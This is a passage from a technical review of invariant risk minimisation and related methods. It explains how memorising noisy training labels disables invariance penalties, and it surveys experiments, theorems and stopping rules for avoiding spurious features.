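In the artificial problem, the premise and the hypothesis are each a single letter, a or b, and the premise implies the hypothesis if the letters match. The experimenters flipped a quarter of the training labels. They then appended a c or a d to the hypothesis, and this extra letter agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other. At test the labels were clean and the extra letter was always misleading. ERM scored 85.3% in training and 0% at test, while IRMv1 scored 75.4% in training and 100% at test.

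This problem has only eight possible inputs, and each occurs with both labels, so no network can memorise the flipped labels. The training accuracies are therefore almost exactly those obtained by using only the appended letter (85%) or only the match (75%). The problem is a useful contrast to Colored MNIST, where every image is different and a network can memorise each wrong label.

For the next stage, Dranker and colleagues trained BERT, a pre-trained language model, on SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs. They put an artificial marker in front of each hypothesis, which matched the label in 70% and 90% of cases in the two environments. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

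| Model | Marker right 80% of the time | Marker right 33% of the time | Marker always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained without markers | 90.0 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| ERM | 93.5 | 85.2 | 79.2 |
| IRMv1 | 92.3 | 87.2 | 83.5 |

When the marker was always wrong, IRMv1 recovered 4.3 of the 9.8 points that ERM had lost. There was little room for improvement because the sentences predict the label about 90% of the time and the marker only 80%, so ERM gained little from using the marker.

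The last stage used naturally occurring shortcuts. In SNLI, some words in the hypothesis give away the label. Negations, for example, suggest a contradiction. In MNLI, a similar dataset, premises and hypotheses that share many words tend to be labelled "entailment". To build the environments, Dranker and colleagues trained a separate model on the shortcut alone and sorted the examples by whether its confident answers were right. On the SNLI examples where the shortcut misleads, IRMv1 reached 65.1% and ERM 62.6%. On MNLI, the scores (F1, which balances the classes) were 64.1 and 62.7. These gains are small given that repeated runs of IRMv1 varied by 2.3 points on SNLI and 3.9 on MNLI. IRMv1 did no better than ERM on two outside test sets built to expose such shortcuts.

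With smaller training sets and natural shortcuts, ERM did better than IRMv1. But some of the failed IRMv1 runs were close to chance even on their training data, so they had collapsed to the null predictor rather than memorised the data. Worse performance with less data is therefore not enough to show that a network has memorised its training set. The BERT accuracies were measured on held-out sentences, so they do not show how closely the model fitted its training labels.

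### Text classifiers with little room to memorise

If memorisation is what disables the penalty, label noise should do little harm to a model that can't memorise it. Grunenwald and colleagues varied the noise in the experiments described earlier, where the linear layer on 768 features was too small to memorise the training labels. In one set-up, they inserted a word that usually matched the label before common words such as "the" and "of", and reversed the match at test. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

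| Dataset | ERM, no label noise | ERM, 25% noise | IRMv1, no label noise | IRMv1, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 80.7 | 30.9 | 73.3 | 80.5 |
| Amazon (helpful reviews) | 41.2 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 67.2 |
| IMDB (film genres) | 51.6 | 7.5 | 68.5 | 73.8 |

Noise made ERM depend on the inserted word, as expected when the genuine features become less reliable. IRMv1's performance stayed level or improved. Grunenwald and colleagues measured accuracy on validation and test texts but not on the training texts, so the layer's size is the only evidence of how closely the model fitted the training data.

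They also tested a natural shortcut, the link between gender and profession in short biographies. The person's gender was the usual one for the profession in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other and none at test. A quarter of the training labels were wrong. Over ten pairs of professions, the average test accuracy was 43% with ERM and 79% with IRMv1. The smallest environments may have had only about 1,000 biographies each, which would bring this experiment closer to memorisation. Thomas Cover showed that a linear classifier can usually fit arbitrary labels on up to about twice as many points as it has weights, which here means about 1,500 points. Two environments of that size would have about 2,000 biographies in total, not far above this limit.

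The benefit was smaller when the shortcut had some meaning of its own. The experimenters used the names of two actors as cues for positive and negative sentiment in film reviews. With a penalty weight of 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57% to 67%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 76% to 72%. Grunenwald and colleagues caution that training the whole language model could give different results, because the extra capacity may allow solutions that satisfy the penalty without generalising.

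### Training for about one pass

Many large models, especially language models, train on most of their data only about once. In a single pass, every batch is new to the network when training computes the loss and the penalty on it, so both estimate their population values, and memorising earlier examples can't make them vanish. Label noise also keeps the loss above zero. Next-word prediction is noisy in this sense because several words can usually follow a given text.

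On Colored MNIST, a predictor that uses only colour, with the 85% confidence that best fits the pooled data, has gradients of $+0.087$ and $-0.087$ in the two environments, so its IRM penalty is 0.0075 in each, however long training lasts. The invariant predictor, with 75% confidence, has a penalty of zero.

Small batches make it harder to measure the difference between the penalties of the invariant predictor and the colour predictor. The squared gradient of a batch of $n$ examples is on average $v/n$ larger than the true value, where $v$ is the variance of the gradient across examples. For the invariant predictor $v$ is about 0.23, so with 30 examples per environment its measured penalty averages about 0.0075, as large as the true penalty of the colour predictor. Larger batches reduce this error, and multiplying the gradients of two separate halves of the batch removes it on average.

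The argument is limited because a network can memorise duplicated examples even in one pass, and fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times. A network can also satisfy the constraint trivially, without memorising anything, if the labels have almost no noise.

The experiments above do not settle the question. Lin and colleagues trained on Colored MNIST for 1,500 steps of gradient descent, or 1,500 passes over the data if each step used the whole sample. Grunenwald and colleagues used 25,000 batches of 256 texts, or between 60 and 90 passes, and their classifier was small. A direct test would need a large network and noise that never repeats. With Colored MNIST this is easy, because one can draw new label flips and colours for every pass over the same digits. If memorising the noise is what disables the penalty, V-REx should then do about as well at width 1,024 as at width 64.

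## Can a learning rule find the invariant predictor among those that fit perfectly?

A perfect fit meets the invariance constraint whatever features it uses, but some of the predictors that fit perfectly may still be invariant. Perhaps a better rule could pick one of them out. Arjovsky and colleagues raised a hope of this kind in the dialogue between Eric and Irma. Irma's example has a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$ of the label:

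$$Y = 10^6\, X_1\alpha_1, \qquad X_2 = 10^6\, e\, Y\alpha_2^\top.$$

Here $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are vectors of length 1, $e$ is 1 in one training environment and 10 in the other, and there are $n$ examples with $2n$ inputs each. Predicting from the cause requires weights of length one million, while predicting from the effect requires weights of one millionth or less. Ordinary training is biased towards small weights, so it favours predicting from the effect. Eric expects a method based on invariance to detect that the regression on $X_1$ is stable once $X_2$ is removed. Invariance could then help large models trained on little data.

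The IRM penalty cannot identify the invariant predictor in Irma's example. If $X_1$ has as many inputs as there are examples, then any weights on $X_2$ can be combined with some weights on $X_1$ to fit the data perfectly, and all these predictors have zero penalty. But the data contain evidence against $X_2$, because a regression on $X_2$ alone has coefficients ten times larger in the first environment than in the second.

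Can any rule that always fits its training data use such evidence? Wald and colleagues proved that, in some simple linear problems, none can.

### A Gaussian model with two environments

In their model the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

$$x = y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta\,\mu_s + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The vector $\mu_c$ is the invariant ("core") signal and $\mu_s$, perpendicular to it, is the spurious one. Their lengths are $r_c$ and $r_s$. Environments differ only in $\theta$, which lies between $-1$ and 1. At $\theta = 1$ the spurious signal agrees with the label, at 0 it is absent, and at $-1$ it is reversed. The training data are $N_1$ examples with $\theta_1 = 1$ and $N_2$ examples with some other value $\theta_2$, or $N$ examples in total.

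A linear classifier $w$ predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. Its error rate in an environment is

$$\epsilon_\theta(w) = Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu_c + \theta\, w\cdot\mu_s}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. The *robust error* is the highest error rate over all $\theta$ from $-1$ to 1. If $w\cdot\mu_s$ is at least as large as $w\cdot\mu_c$, reversing the spurious signal cancels or outweighs the core signal, and the robust error is at least one half.

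Invariance here means that the same score implies the same label probability in both environments. Given a score $s = w\cdot x$, the log-odds of the label are $2s\,(w\cdot\mu_c + \theta\,w\cdot\mu_s)/(\sigma^2\|w\|^2)$, so invariance holds only if $w\cdot\mu_s = 0$. Wald and colleagues show that several other criteria reduce to this condition, including V-REx's goal of equal risks and some common definitions of fairness.

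They also need a precise notion of interpolation. With unlimited capacity, one can make any classifier fit the sample by adding special cases for the training points, which is not the kind of fit they wanted to study. They therefore require a positive *normalised margin* $\gamma$, meaning that for every training example

$$\frac{y\,(w\cdot x)}{\|w\|} > \gamma\sqrt{\sigma^2 d}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{\sigma^2 d}$ is roughly the length of an input, which makes margins comparable across dimensions.

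### The theorem

Theorem 1 of *Malign Overfitting* holds for any sample sizes above 65, any target error $\epsilon > 0$ and any margin $\gamma$ up to $1/(4\sqrt{N})$, provided that $\theta_2$ is not too negative. For each such choice, there are values of $d$, $\sigma$, $r_c$ and $r_s$ for which three statements hold, each with probability at least 99%:

1. Invariance is attainable. A particular two-stage algorithm learns a classifier with robust error below $\epsilon$ from the sample.
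2. Interpolation is attainable. The plain average of $y\,x$ over the sample separates the training data with a normalised margin above $1/(4\sqrt{N})$.
3. Interpolation rules out invariance. If $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ point in random directions, any classifier that a rule learns from the sample has robust error of at least one half if its normalised margin exceeds $\gamma$.

The third statement applies to learning rules with any loss and any penalty, including rules that are given the environment each example came from. Earlier negative results concerned particular methods, such as maximum-margin classifiers or reweighting.

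Invariant interpolators exist, so the rules must fail for another reason. The vector $\mu_c$ is an invariant classifier, and when $\epsilon$ is small enough it separates the training data with high probability. Subtracting the spurious part $y\,\theta\,\mu_s$ from each training input before averaging gives another. Its margin is about $1/(4\sqrt{N})$, as large as the margin in the second statement, but building it requires knowing $\mu_s$. Wald and colleagues tried this in a simulation by training on data without the spurious part. In high enough dimension, the resulting classifier fitted its training data and was accurate in the worst environment.

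### Why a margin forces weight onto the spurious signal

The proof first narrows down which classifiers matter. A sample of $N$ examples spans at most $N$ of the $d$ dimensions. Because $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ point in random directions, the sample gives no information about where their parts outside this span lie. Any component of $w$ outside the span is therefore a blind guess, and in high dimension a blind guess is almost perpendicular to both signals. That leaves weighted sums of the training examples,

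$$w = \sum_i \beta_i\, y_i x_i.$$

The proof then shows that a margin forces these sums to include the spurious signal. It sets $\sigma^2 = 1/d$, so that the noise in each example has length about 1, and makes the two signals much shorter. Because the noise vectors of different examples are also almost perpendicular in high dimension, the score of a training example comes almost entirely from its own coefficient $\beta_i$. If $w$ has length 1, a margin of $\gamma$ requires every $\beta_i$ to be at least about $\gamma$. But each example from the first environment also contains $\mu_s$, so fitting all of them produces a spurious component of at least $N_1\gamma\,r_s^2$.

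Could the second environment dilute it? If $\theta_2 = 0$, its examples carry only the core signal, so a rule would do well to give them large coefficients. The length of $w$ limits this, because the squared coefficients sum to about 1. In this approximation, the ratio of the spurious component to the core component satisfies

$$\frac{w\cdot\mu_s}{w\cdot\mu_c} \;\ge\; \frac{r_s^2}{r_c^2}\cdot\frac{N_1\gamma}{N_1\gamma + \sqrt{N_2(1 - N_1\gamma^2)}}.$$

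With 800 and 100 examples and a spurious signal twice as long as the core signal, the largest possible margin is about $1/\sqrt{900} = 1/30$. The smallest possible ratios are then:

| Margin, as a share of the largest possible | Smallest ratio of spurious to core component |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 |
| 1/2 | 2.4 |
| 1/4 | 1.6 |
| 1/8 | 1.0 |
| 1/40 | 0.25 |

If the ratio is 1 or more, the robust error is at least one half. In this problem, then, a separating classifier with a very small margin could still be robust.

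This is consistent with the theorem, because the problem in the theorem can depend on the margin. For a rule with a margin of 1/40 of the maximum, there is another problem, with a weaker core signal, on which that rule fails. The theorem does not show that every positive margin fails on the same problem. Wald and colleagues therefore conclude that no interpolating rule can be *consistently* invariant.

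### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem requires $\theta_2 > -N_1\gamma/\sqrt{288N_2}$ because examples with a reversed spurious signal can cancel the spurious component from the first environment. With 800 examples in the first environment, 100 in the second, and the largest margin the theorem allows, $\theta_2$ must be above about $-0.04$. For the theorem to cover every $\theta_2$ down to $-1$, the first environment would need at least 4,600 times as many examples as the second. With the same example counts of 800 and 100, the constants in the proof require more than a trillion dimensions. These constants are sufficient but probably far from necessary, since simulations show a similar failure in much smaller problems.

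The random directions are a stronger restriction, because they give the learning rule no advance information about which directions matter. If $\mu_c$ were fixed, a rule could output it without looking at the data. Real networks lie between these cases, because their architecture and any pre-training make some features easier to learn than others. This could help a network find an invariant interpolator, but it could also make the spurious feature easier to find, as with large green textures in pictures of cows.

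The theorem also covers only linear classifiers and Gaussian data. Wald and colleagues argue that a reasonable method should succeed in such a simple case, so its failure there is informative. They expect the result to extend to non-linear classifiers but leave this to future work.

### Where IRMv1 ends up

A rule could escape the third statement on a given problem by choosing a separating classifier with a very small margin. IRMv1 does the opposite, since its linear solutions on separable data tend towards the maximum-margin classifier as a penalty on the weights vanishes. The proof by Wald and colleagues needs a loss $\ell$ that falls fast enough at large margins. It requires, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

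$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{\ell\big((1-\delta)\,t\big)}{\ell(t)} = \infty,$$

and the same for the derivative of the loss. Logistic and exponential losses meet this condition.

Under this condition, if two separating classifiers of equal length are scaled up equally, the one with the smaller margin eventually has a larger loss from its worst example alone than the other has from all its examples combined. The same is true of the IRM penalty.

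In the approximation above, the maximum-margin classifier gives every example the same coefficient, so it points along the plain average of $y\,x$. With 800 and 100 examples, its spurious component is 3.6 times its core component. It would misclassify most examples if the spurious signal were fully reversed.

The simulation in which IRMv1 came to match ERM as the dimension grew used these settings, with $\theta$ equal to 1 and 0, $r_s = 2$, $r_c = 1$ and 15 random draws of the data for each dimension. The invariance methods began to fit the training data perfectly above roughly 100 dimensions. Wald and colleagues made the first environment much larger than the second, the case in which their theory predicts the clearest failure. The experiment therefore confirms the theory but doesn't show how common such failures are.

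### A two-stage algorithm

The algorithm in the first statement of the theorem did stay robust as the dimension grew. It works as follows:

1. Split the training data of each environment into two halves.
2. On the first halves, compute a separate classifier for each environment, $w_1$ and $w_2$, by averaging $y\,x$.
3. Combine them into $f(x) = v_1\,(w_1\cdot x) + v_2\,(w_2\cdot x)$, which leaves only the two numbers $v_1$ and $v_2$ to choose. Fix their scale by setting the larger absolute value to 1.
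4. On the second halves, require the average score of the positive examples to be the same in both environments. This leaves two candidates, which differ only in sign.
5. Keep the candidate whose scores agree better with the labels.

Apart from noise, $w_e$ equals $\mu_c + \theta_e\mu_s$. The requirement in step 4 then becomes $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 = 0$, which removes the spurious signal. If $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = \tfrac12$, the solution is $v_1 = -\tfrac12$ and $v_2 = 1$, and the combined classifier is $\tfrac12\mu_c$ plus noise. If the two environments had the same $\theta$, removing the spurious signal would also remove the core signal. The guarantee in the paper's main text therefore assumes that the two $\theta$ values differ by more than 0.1.

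The theorem does not apply to the algorithm because its final classifier need not fit the training data. Each of the 400 examples from the first environment in step 2 has a share of 1/400 in $w_1$, so memorised noise adds about 0.0025 to its score under $w_1$. The combined classifier multiplies this by $-\tfrac12$. Under the assumptions of the proof, the core signal adds less than 0.00002, which is far too little to make up for it. The classifier therefore mislabels nearly all of these 400 training examples, even though it is accurate on new ones, so no rule that fits its training data could choose it.

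The fresh data in step 4 matter for the same reason. If we imposed the requirement on the first halves instead, with 400 and 50 examples, the average scores would mostly reflect memorised noise, which contributes $v_1/400$ in the first environment and $v_2/50$ in the second. Making these equal gives $v_1 = 8v_2$. Since $8w_1 + w_2$ is proportional to the sum of $y\,x$ over all 450 examples, the requirement would give the interpolating classifier of the second statement again.

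### A test on bird photographs

Wald and colleagues tried a version of the algorithm on Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto water and land backgrounds. Most birds appear on the matching background. They used a pre-trained ResNet-18 to turn each of the 4,795 training images into 512 features. They then multiplied these features by a random matrix and set negative values to zero, producing between 50 and 2,500 new features. The number of new features controlled how closely a logistic regression trained on them could fit the data.

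The aim was for the classifier to miss water birds equally often on both backgrounds. A fairness penalty on the difference in miss rates replaced the IRM penalty, and each experiment ran 25 times. With fewer than about 1,000 features, adding the penalty to ordinary training reduced the difference on the test set. With about 1,000 or more, the classifier fitted its training data perfectly and the penalty became ineffective. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, whatever the number of features.

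This version trained the first-stage classifiers by ERM and used the whole training set in both stages, so fresh data can't explain its success. It may have worked more because the second stage fitted only two numbers, and because each first-stage classifier was trained on one background, so its training data excluded images with the other. The experiment used at most 2,500 features for 4,795 images, far from the extreme dimensions of the theorem. It supports the idea of applying a penalty to a small final stage, but it does not test IRM itself.

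### Losses designed for interpolating models

Research on *importance weighting* offers some hope for rules that do fit perfectly. This method multiplies each training example's loss by a weight that is larger for examples that are more common at test than in training. Byrd and Lipton found that these weights had little effect on large networks trained to a perfect fit. Xu, Ye and Ruan then proved that, on separable data, gradient descent on a weighted logistic loss still converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier. This is because a weight of 3 acts like three copies of an example, and duplicates don't change that classifier.

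Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the loss function instead of interpolation. The logistic loss falls exponentially with the margin, so in the long run only the examples with the smallest margins matter. They propose a loss that falls like a power of the margin, such as $1/m$ at margin $m$. For linear classifiers on separable data, they proved that gradient descent with small steps converges to the direction $\theta$ of length 1 that minimises

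$$\sum_i \frac{u_i}{(y_i\, x_i\cdot\theta)^{\alpha}}$$

among those that separate the data, where $u_i$ is the weight of example $i$ and $\alpha$ is the power. This direction depends on the weights.

Two training examples are enough to show the difference. Let $y_1x_1$ and $y_2x_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors, with weights 1 and $u$. The maximum-margin classifier gives both examples a margin of 0.71 for any $u$. With the loss $1/m$, the second margin is $u^{1/3}$ times the first, so $u = 8$ gives margins of 0.45 and 0.89.

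Wang and colleagues analysed data with two classes that are equally common at test, but one is $\tau$ times as common as the other in training. The textbook weight for the rare class is $\tau$. They proved a bound on the test error for weights close to $\tau^3$, and the cube root explains the difference. The bound goes to zero in a suitable high-dimensional limit, while the error of the maximum-margin classifier stays at 1/8 or more when the imbalance is severe.

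They also trained neural networks, with ten runs per setting, and continued training after the networks reached 100% training accuracy. One task was to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training set. The other was to predict hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender. The smallest of its four groups had 33 training images. Weights made little difference under cross-entropy but gave significant gains under the new loss, which improved test accuracy by as much as 9%. On the animal task, a competing loss did 2% better after more extensive tuning. The experiments show that an interpolating network can respond to information about groups.

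This is compatible with Wald and colleagues' theorem. In Wang and colleagues' theory, only the class proportions change, so there is no spurious direction to remove. The CelebA task is closer to the theorem's setting, but its network was pre-trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, so it did not start from random directions.

If the examples in the Gaussian model with 800 and 100 examples are weighted, their coefficients are proportional to the cube roots of the weights. For the core component to exceed the spurious one, each example from the second environment needs a coefficient more than 24 times as large as one from the first, and so a weight about 14,000 times as large. The margin on the first environment then falls below one eighth of the largest possible, which is the range where the table above allows a robust classifier. This works only because the second environment has no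 spurious signal, and whoever sets the weights has to know which environment to favour.

Changing the loss in this way would not fix the IRM penalty. Under the loss $1/m$, multiplying all outputs by $w$ gives $1/(wm)$, whose derivative at $w = 1$ is $-1/m$. Once every margin is large enough for this formula to apply, the IRM penalty in each environment is the square of that environment's training risk. The penalty therefore adds no information about the features beyond the risk, and it shrinks faster than the risk as the fit improves.

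## When should a training run stop?

If no method that fits its training data perfectly can be relied on to find the invariant predictor, the obvious remedy is to stop training before the fit becomes perfect. A *stopping rule* needs some measurement to show when to stop. For Colored MNIST, we can calculate each candidate measurement for five simple predictors. In the two rows with memory, the network has memorised every training picture that its rule gets wrong, and all its outputs are $+5$ or $-5$.

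| Predictor | Training accuracy | Training loss | IRM penalty on training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 50% |
| Colour, 85% confidence | 85% | 0.423 | 0.0075 | 10% |
| Colour plus memory | 100% | 0.007 | 0.001 | 10% |
| Digit, 75% confidence | 75% | 0.562 | 0 | 75% |
| Digit plus memory | 100% | 0.007 | 0.001 | 75% |

The penalty is for one of the two environments, and the loss is the average over both. A good stopping rule would end the run at the point shown in the fourth row.

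### Stopping on the training penalty or the training loss

A rule that stops training as soon as the training penalty is small would end the run at the first step, because an untrained network is close to the null predictor. If we require a minimum number of steps, the rule can instead stop the run when the network has memorised its sample. In the ERM runs of Lin and colleagues, the penalty started low, rose, and returned to zero while most predictions still depended on colour.

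Looking at the loss as well would separate these cases. When the penalty is small, a loss of 0.69 indicates the null predictor and a loss near zero indicates memorisation. But recognising the digit predictor this way requires knowing in advance that its loss should be about 0.56.

Another common rule is to stop when the training loss stops falling. This is reasonable for a model that can't memorise its labels, because its loss levels off at a value set by the label noise. In a large network, the loss levels off only after the network has memorised the noise too. The rule therefore selects predictors that satisfy the invariance constraint trivially.

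### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured the cost of training until the loss levels off, which they describe as widespread practice for image models. They studied a related method, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

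$$\min_\theta \max_g \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big].$$

Each group combines a label with a value of the spurious feature, such as water birds on land backgrounds. Some groups therefore contain only examples on which the shortcut misleads. One has to know the shortcut to form these groups, but not to use IRM. Group DRO still has the same weakness as IRM at a perfect fit, because the worst group's loss is then zero whatever features the network uses.

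The experiments used a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on the CelebA portraits, and BERT on MNLI, where the shortcut is the link between negation and contradiction. The smallest groups had 56 of 4,795 training examples, 1,387 of 162,770 and 1,521 of 206,175. Test accuracies in the worst group, in per cent, were:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MNLI, ERM | MNLI, group DRO |
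|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

In the first row, every model classified at least 99% of its worst training group correctly. The problem did not show in average test accuracy, which was 97.3%, 94.8% and 82.5% for ERM on the three tasks. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO did not improve results here. This fits the results on CelebA and MNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO was 17 points better even at convergence.

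For the second row, they raised the weight penalty coefficient from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. A stronger penalty did not help BERT on MNLI. For the third row, they trained for a small, fixed number of passes over the data. Group DRO then classified only 74% to 85% of its worst training group correctly, but it did much better on the same group at test. Its average test accuracy was one to three points lower than ERM's.

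Early stopping made ERM much worse on both image tasks. On Waterbirds, the early-stopped ERM model had learned to rely on the background and classified only 7% of the worst training group correctly. Stopping early keeps the training losses informative, so an objective designed to discourage a shortcut can still do so, but it does not remove the shortcut by itself.

A single stopping time may also suit some groups better than others. In the group DRO run on Waterbirds with a strong penalty on the weights, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point below in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, where $C$ is a tunable constant, so that training emphasises small groups more.

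### Held-out data from the training environments

Memorising training pictures does not help with new ones, so a rule can use held-out pictures from the same environments. For the five predictors, the expected measurements on such pictures are:

| Predictor | Average accuracy | Loss in the worse environment | Average IRM penalty | Variance of the two risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
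| Colour, 85% confidence | 85% | 0.509 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| Colour plus memory | 85% | 1.007 | 0.576 | 0.0625 |
| Digit, 75% confidence | 75% | 0.562 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit plus memory | 75% | 1.257 | 1.480 | 0 |

Both networks with memory now have a loss above 1, so held-out data reveal memorisation. Only some measurements on those data also reveal the use of colour. Held-out accuracy favours colour over the digit by 10 points, and the loss in the worse environment is also lower for colour, at 0.509 against 0.562. In practice, minimising the worst training environment's risk favours colour too. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, report that this method reached 88.9% accuracy in training and 22.3% at test on Colored MNIST.

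On held-out data, the IRM penalty is lower for the digit predictor than for the colour predictor, but of the two memorising networks, the one that reads the digit has the higher penalty. This is because the penalty increases with overconfidence, and the digit network is wrong more often at the same confidence. Multiplying all outputs by a common factor that minimises the pooled held-out loss, before computing the penalty, corrects the ranking. The penalty is then 0.0075 for the colour network and zero for the digit network. The variance of the risks, which V-REx penalises, is lower for the digit network even without this rescaling, because the digit is equally reliable in both environments.

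A stopping rule that used only the held-out penalty could still select the null predictor, so the rule must also include the risk. One option is to compute the whole IRMv1 objective on held-out data. With 5,000 held-out pictures per environment and $\lambda = 100$, the objective would be about 1.13 for the digit predictor, 1.39 for the null predictor and 2.35 for the colour predictor. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, a common choice for training, sampling error in the squared gradients would add about 0.9 to the digit predictor's objective and nothing to the null predictor's, so the null predictor would usually have the lowest objective. The penalty weight for choosing a stopping time should therefore be much smaller than the weight for training.

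Published comparisons usually choose a model by held-out accuracy instead. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method without a strategy for choosing among trained models "should be regarded as incomplete". It introduces DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets, nine methods and three criteria for this choice, which use data from the training environments, from an environment kept out of training, or from the test environment. In its experiments, carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the best methods available.

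Data held out from the training environments is the most common choice for deciding when to stop. *PGrad* (2023), a paper on another training method, is typical. It holds out 20% of the data from each environment and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the held-out data.

This criterion works badly on Colored MNIST. When Krueger and colleagues used it in DomainBed, V-REx scored 52.1%, compared with published scores of 52.0% for ERM and 51.8% for IRM. In the original set-up, V-REx had reached 68.7% and IRM 66.9%, but Krueger and colleagues mark some results in that comparison as tuned on the test set.

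DomainBed tests on each environment in turn and averages the results, which probably explains why all three scores are close to 52%. If colour is right 80% or 90% of the time in the test environment, the training data includes the reversed environment. Colour then predicts the label poorly across the pooled data, so even ERM learns the digit and should score about 73%. If the test environment is the reversed one, a colour predictor scores 10%. The average of 73, 73 and 10 is 52, so IRM and V-REx seem to have learned a colour predictor in the only difficult case, where the reversed environment is held out for testing. Even if a run had produced a good digit predictor partway through training, the criterion would have rejected it because of its lower held-out accuracy.

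Held-out data from the training environments cannot reveal a spurious feature that always predicts the label correctly in those environments. If colour matches shape in every training picture, it also matches in every held-out picture, and all predictors that fit perfectly have zero loss and zero penalty on both sets. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, discuss this case for a method that trains several networks in turn to collect different features. They stop after the first network if it makes no errors on either the training or the held-out data, because its features are already invariant across the training environments. They call this "a degeneracy of the invariant training concept".

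### A validation environment

Accuracy is a better stopping criterion when it is measured on an environment kept entirely out of training. The relation between colour and label doesn't have to be reversed in that environment. The digit is right 75% of the time, so accuracy favours the digit predictor wherever colour is right less often than that. If colour were right 70% of the time in the held-out environment and all three environments were equally large, adding it to the pooled training data would not change ERM's choice, because colour would still be right in 80% of the pooled examples.

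Using the test environment to decide when to stop training would also reveal the problem, but accuracy there would no longer measure how well the method does in an unknown environment. Krueger and colleagues call such access inappropriate because the aim is to find methods that generalise to unknown test distributions.

A validation environment may still be of little use if results vary too much between runs. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals in which the task is to detect tumours. Three hospitals supplied 302,436 training images and a fourth supplied the test images. The researchers chose the settings either on 33,560 held-out images from the training hospitals or on 34,904 images from the fifth hospital. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

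| Method | Settings chosen on the training hospitals | Settings chosen on another hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 ± 9.8 | 70.2 ± 8.7 |
| IRMv1, after ERM pretraining | 68.6 ± 6.8 | 68.5 ± 6.2 |
| V-REx, after ERM pretraining | 69.1 ± 8.1 | 69.1 ± 13.2 |
| ERM on frozen features | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.6 ± 2.6 |
| IRMv1 on frozen features | 78.0 ± 2.1 | 79.1 ± 2.1 |
| V-REx on frozen features | 77.9 ± 2.7 | 79.5 ± 2.7 |

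The "frozen features" come from Zhang and colleagues' method, which combines the features of two differently trained networks and then holds them fixed. In the first three rows, the standard deviations over five runs are much larger than any benefit from the extra hospital. With frozen features, all three methods did better and varied less, and validation accuracy predicted test accuracy more reliably. The extra hospital then added between 0.4 and 1.6 points, still less than one standard deviation.

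### A ceiling on training accuracy

Without a validation environment, the noise level can sometimes indicate when to stop. On Colored MNIST, a predictor that uses only the digit cannot be right more than 75% of the time on the population. A training accuracy clearly above 75% therefore means the network is using colour, memorising pictures, or both, which suggests stopping when training accuracy passes 75%. This rule is deduced from the arithmetic of Colored MNIST, and neither Lin and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested it.

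With 10,000 training pictures, the accuracy of the best digit predictor on the sample has a standard error of 0.4 points, so a training accuracy above 76% would be suspicious. In the published results for 50,000 pictures, IRM and V-REx stayed below the 75% ceiling in training and did well at test, while ERM and the method that minimises the worst environment's risk ended more than 10 points above it and did badly. If the run begins with ERM, accuracy will probably be above the ceiling when the penalty starts. In that case, the stopping rule should apply only after the penalty has brought accuracy below 75%, and the run should stop if accuracy rises above 75% again.

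The rule has four weaknesses:

- It can react late. A network that reads digits well enough to be right 67% of the time can memorise about a quarter of its mistakes before its training accuracy reaches 75%.
- Accuracy can miss the use of colour when the digit is more reliable. With 10% label noise, ERM's answers follow the digit even though its confidence depends on the colour. A limit on the loss would work better here, because the best possible loss is 0.33 with the digit alone but 0.22 with both features.
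- If the labels contain no noise and the invariant features determine them, the ceiling is 100% and no training accuracy can exceed it.
- In real problems the ceiling is rarely known. Suppose that two annotators make independent mistakes on a two-class task, each with probability $\varepsilon$. They then disagree with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so a disagreement rate of 37.5% implies 25% noise. But the ceiling also depends on how much the invariant features reveal about the true label, which such a comparison doesn't measure.

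### Early stopping with IRMv1

Lin and colleagues tested early stopping and weight decay on Colored MNIST with 10,000 training images, where memorisation is a serious problem. The usual weight decay in their experiments is 0.001. Accuracies for IRMv1, in per cent, were:

| Weight decay | Early stopping | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
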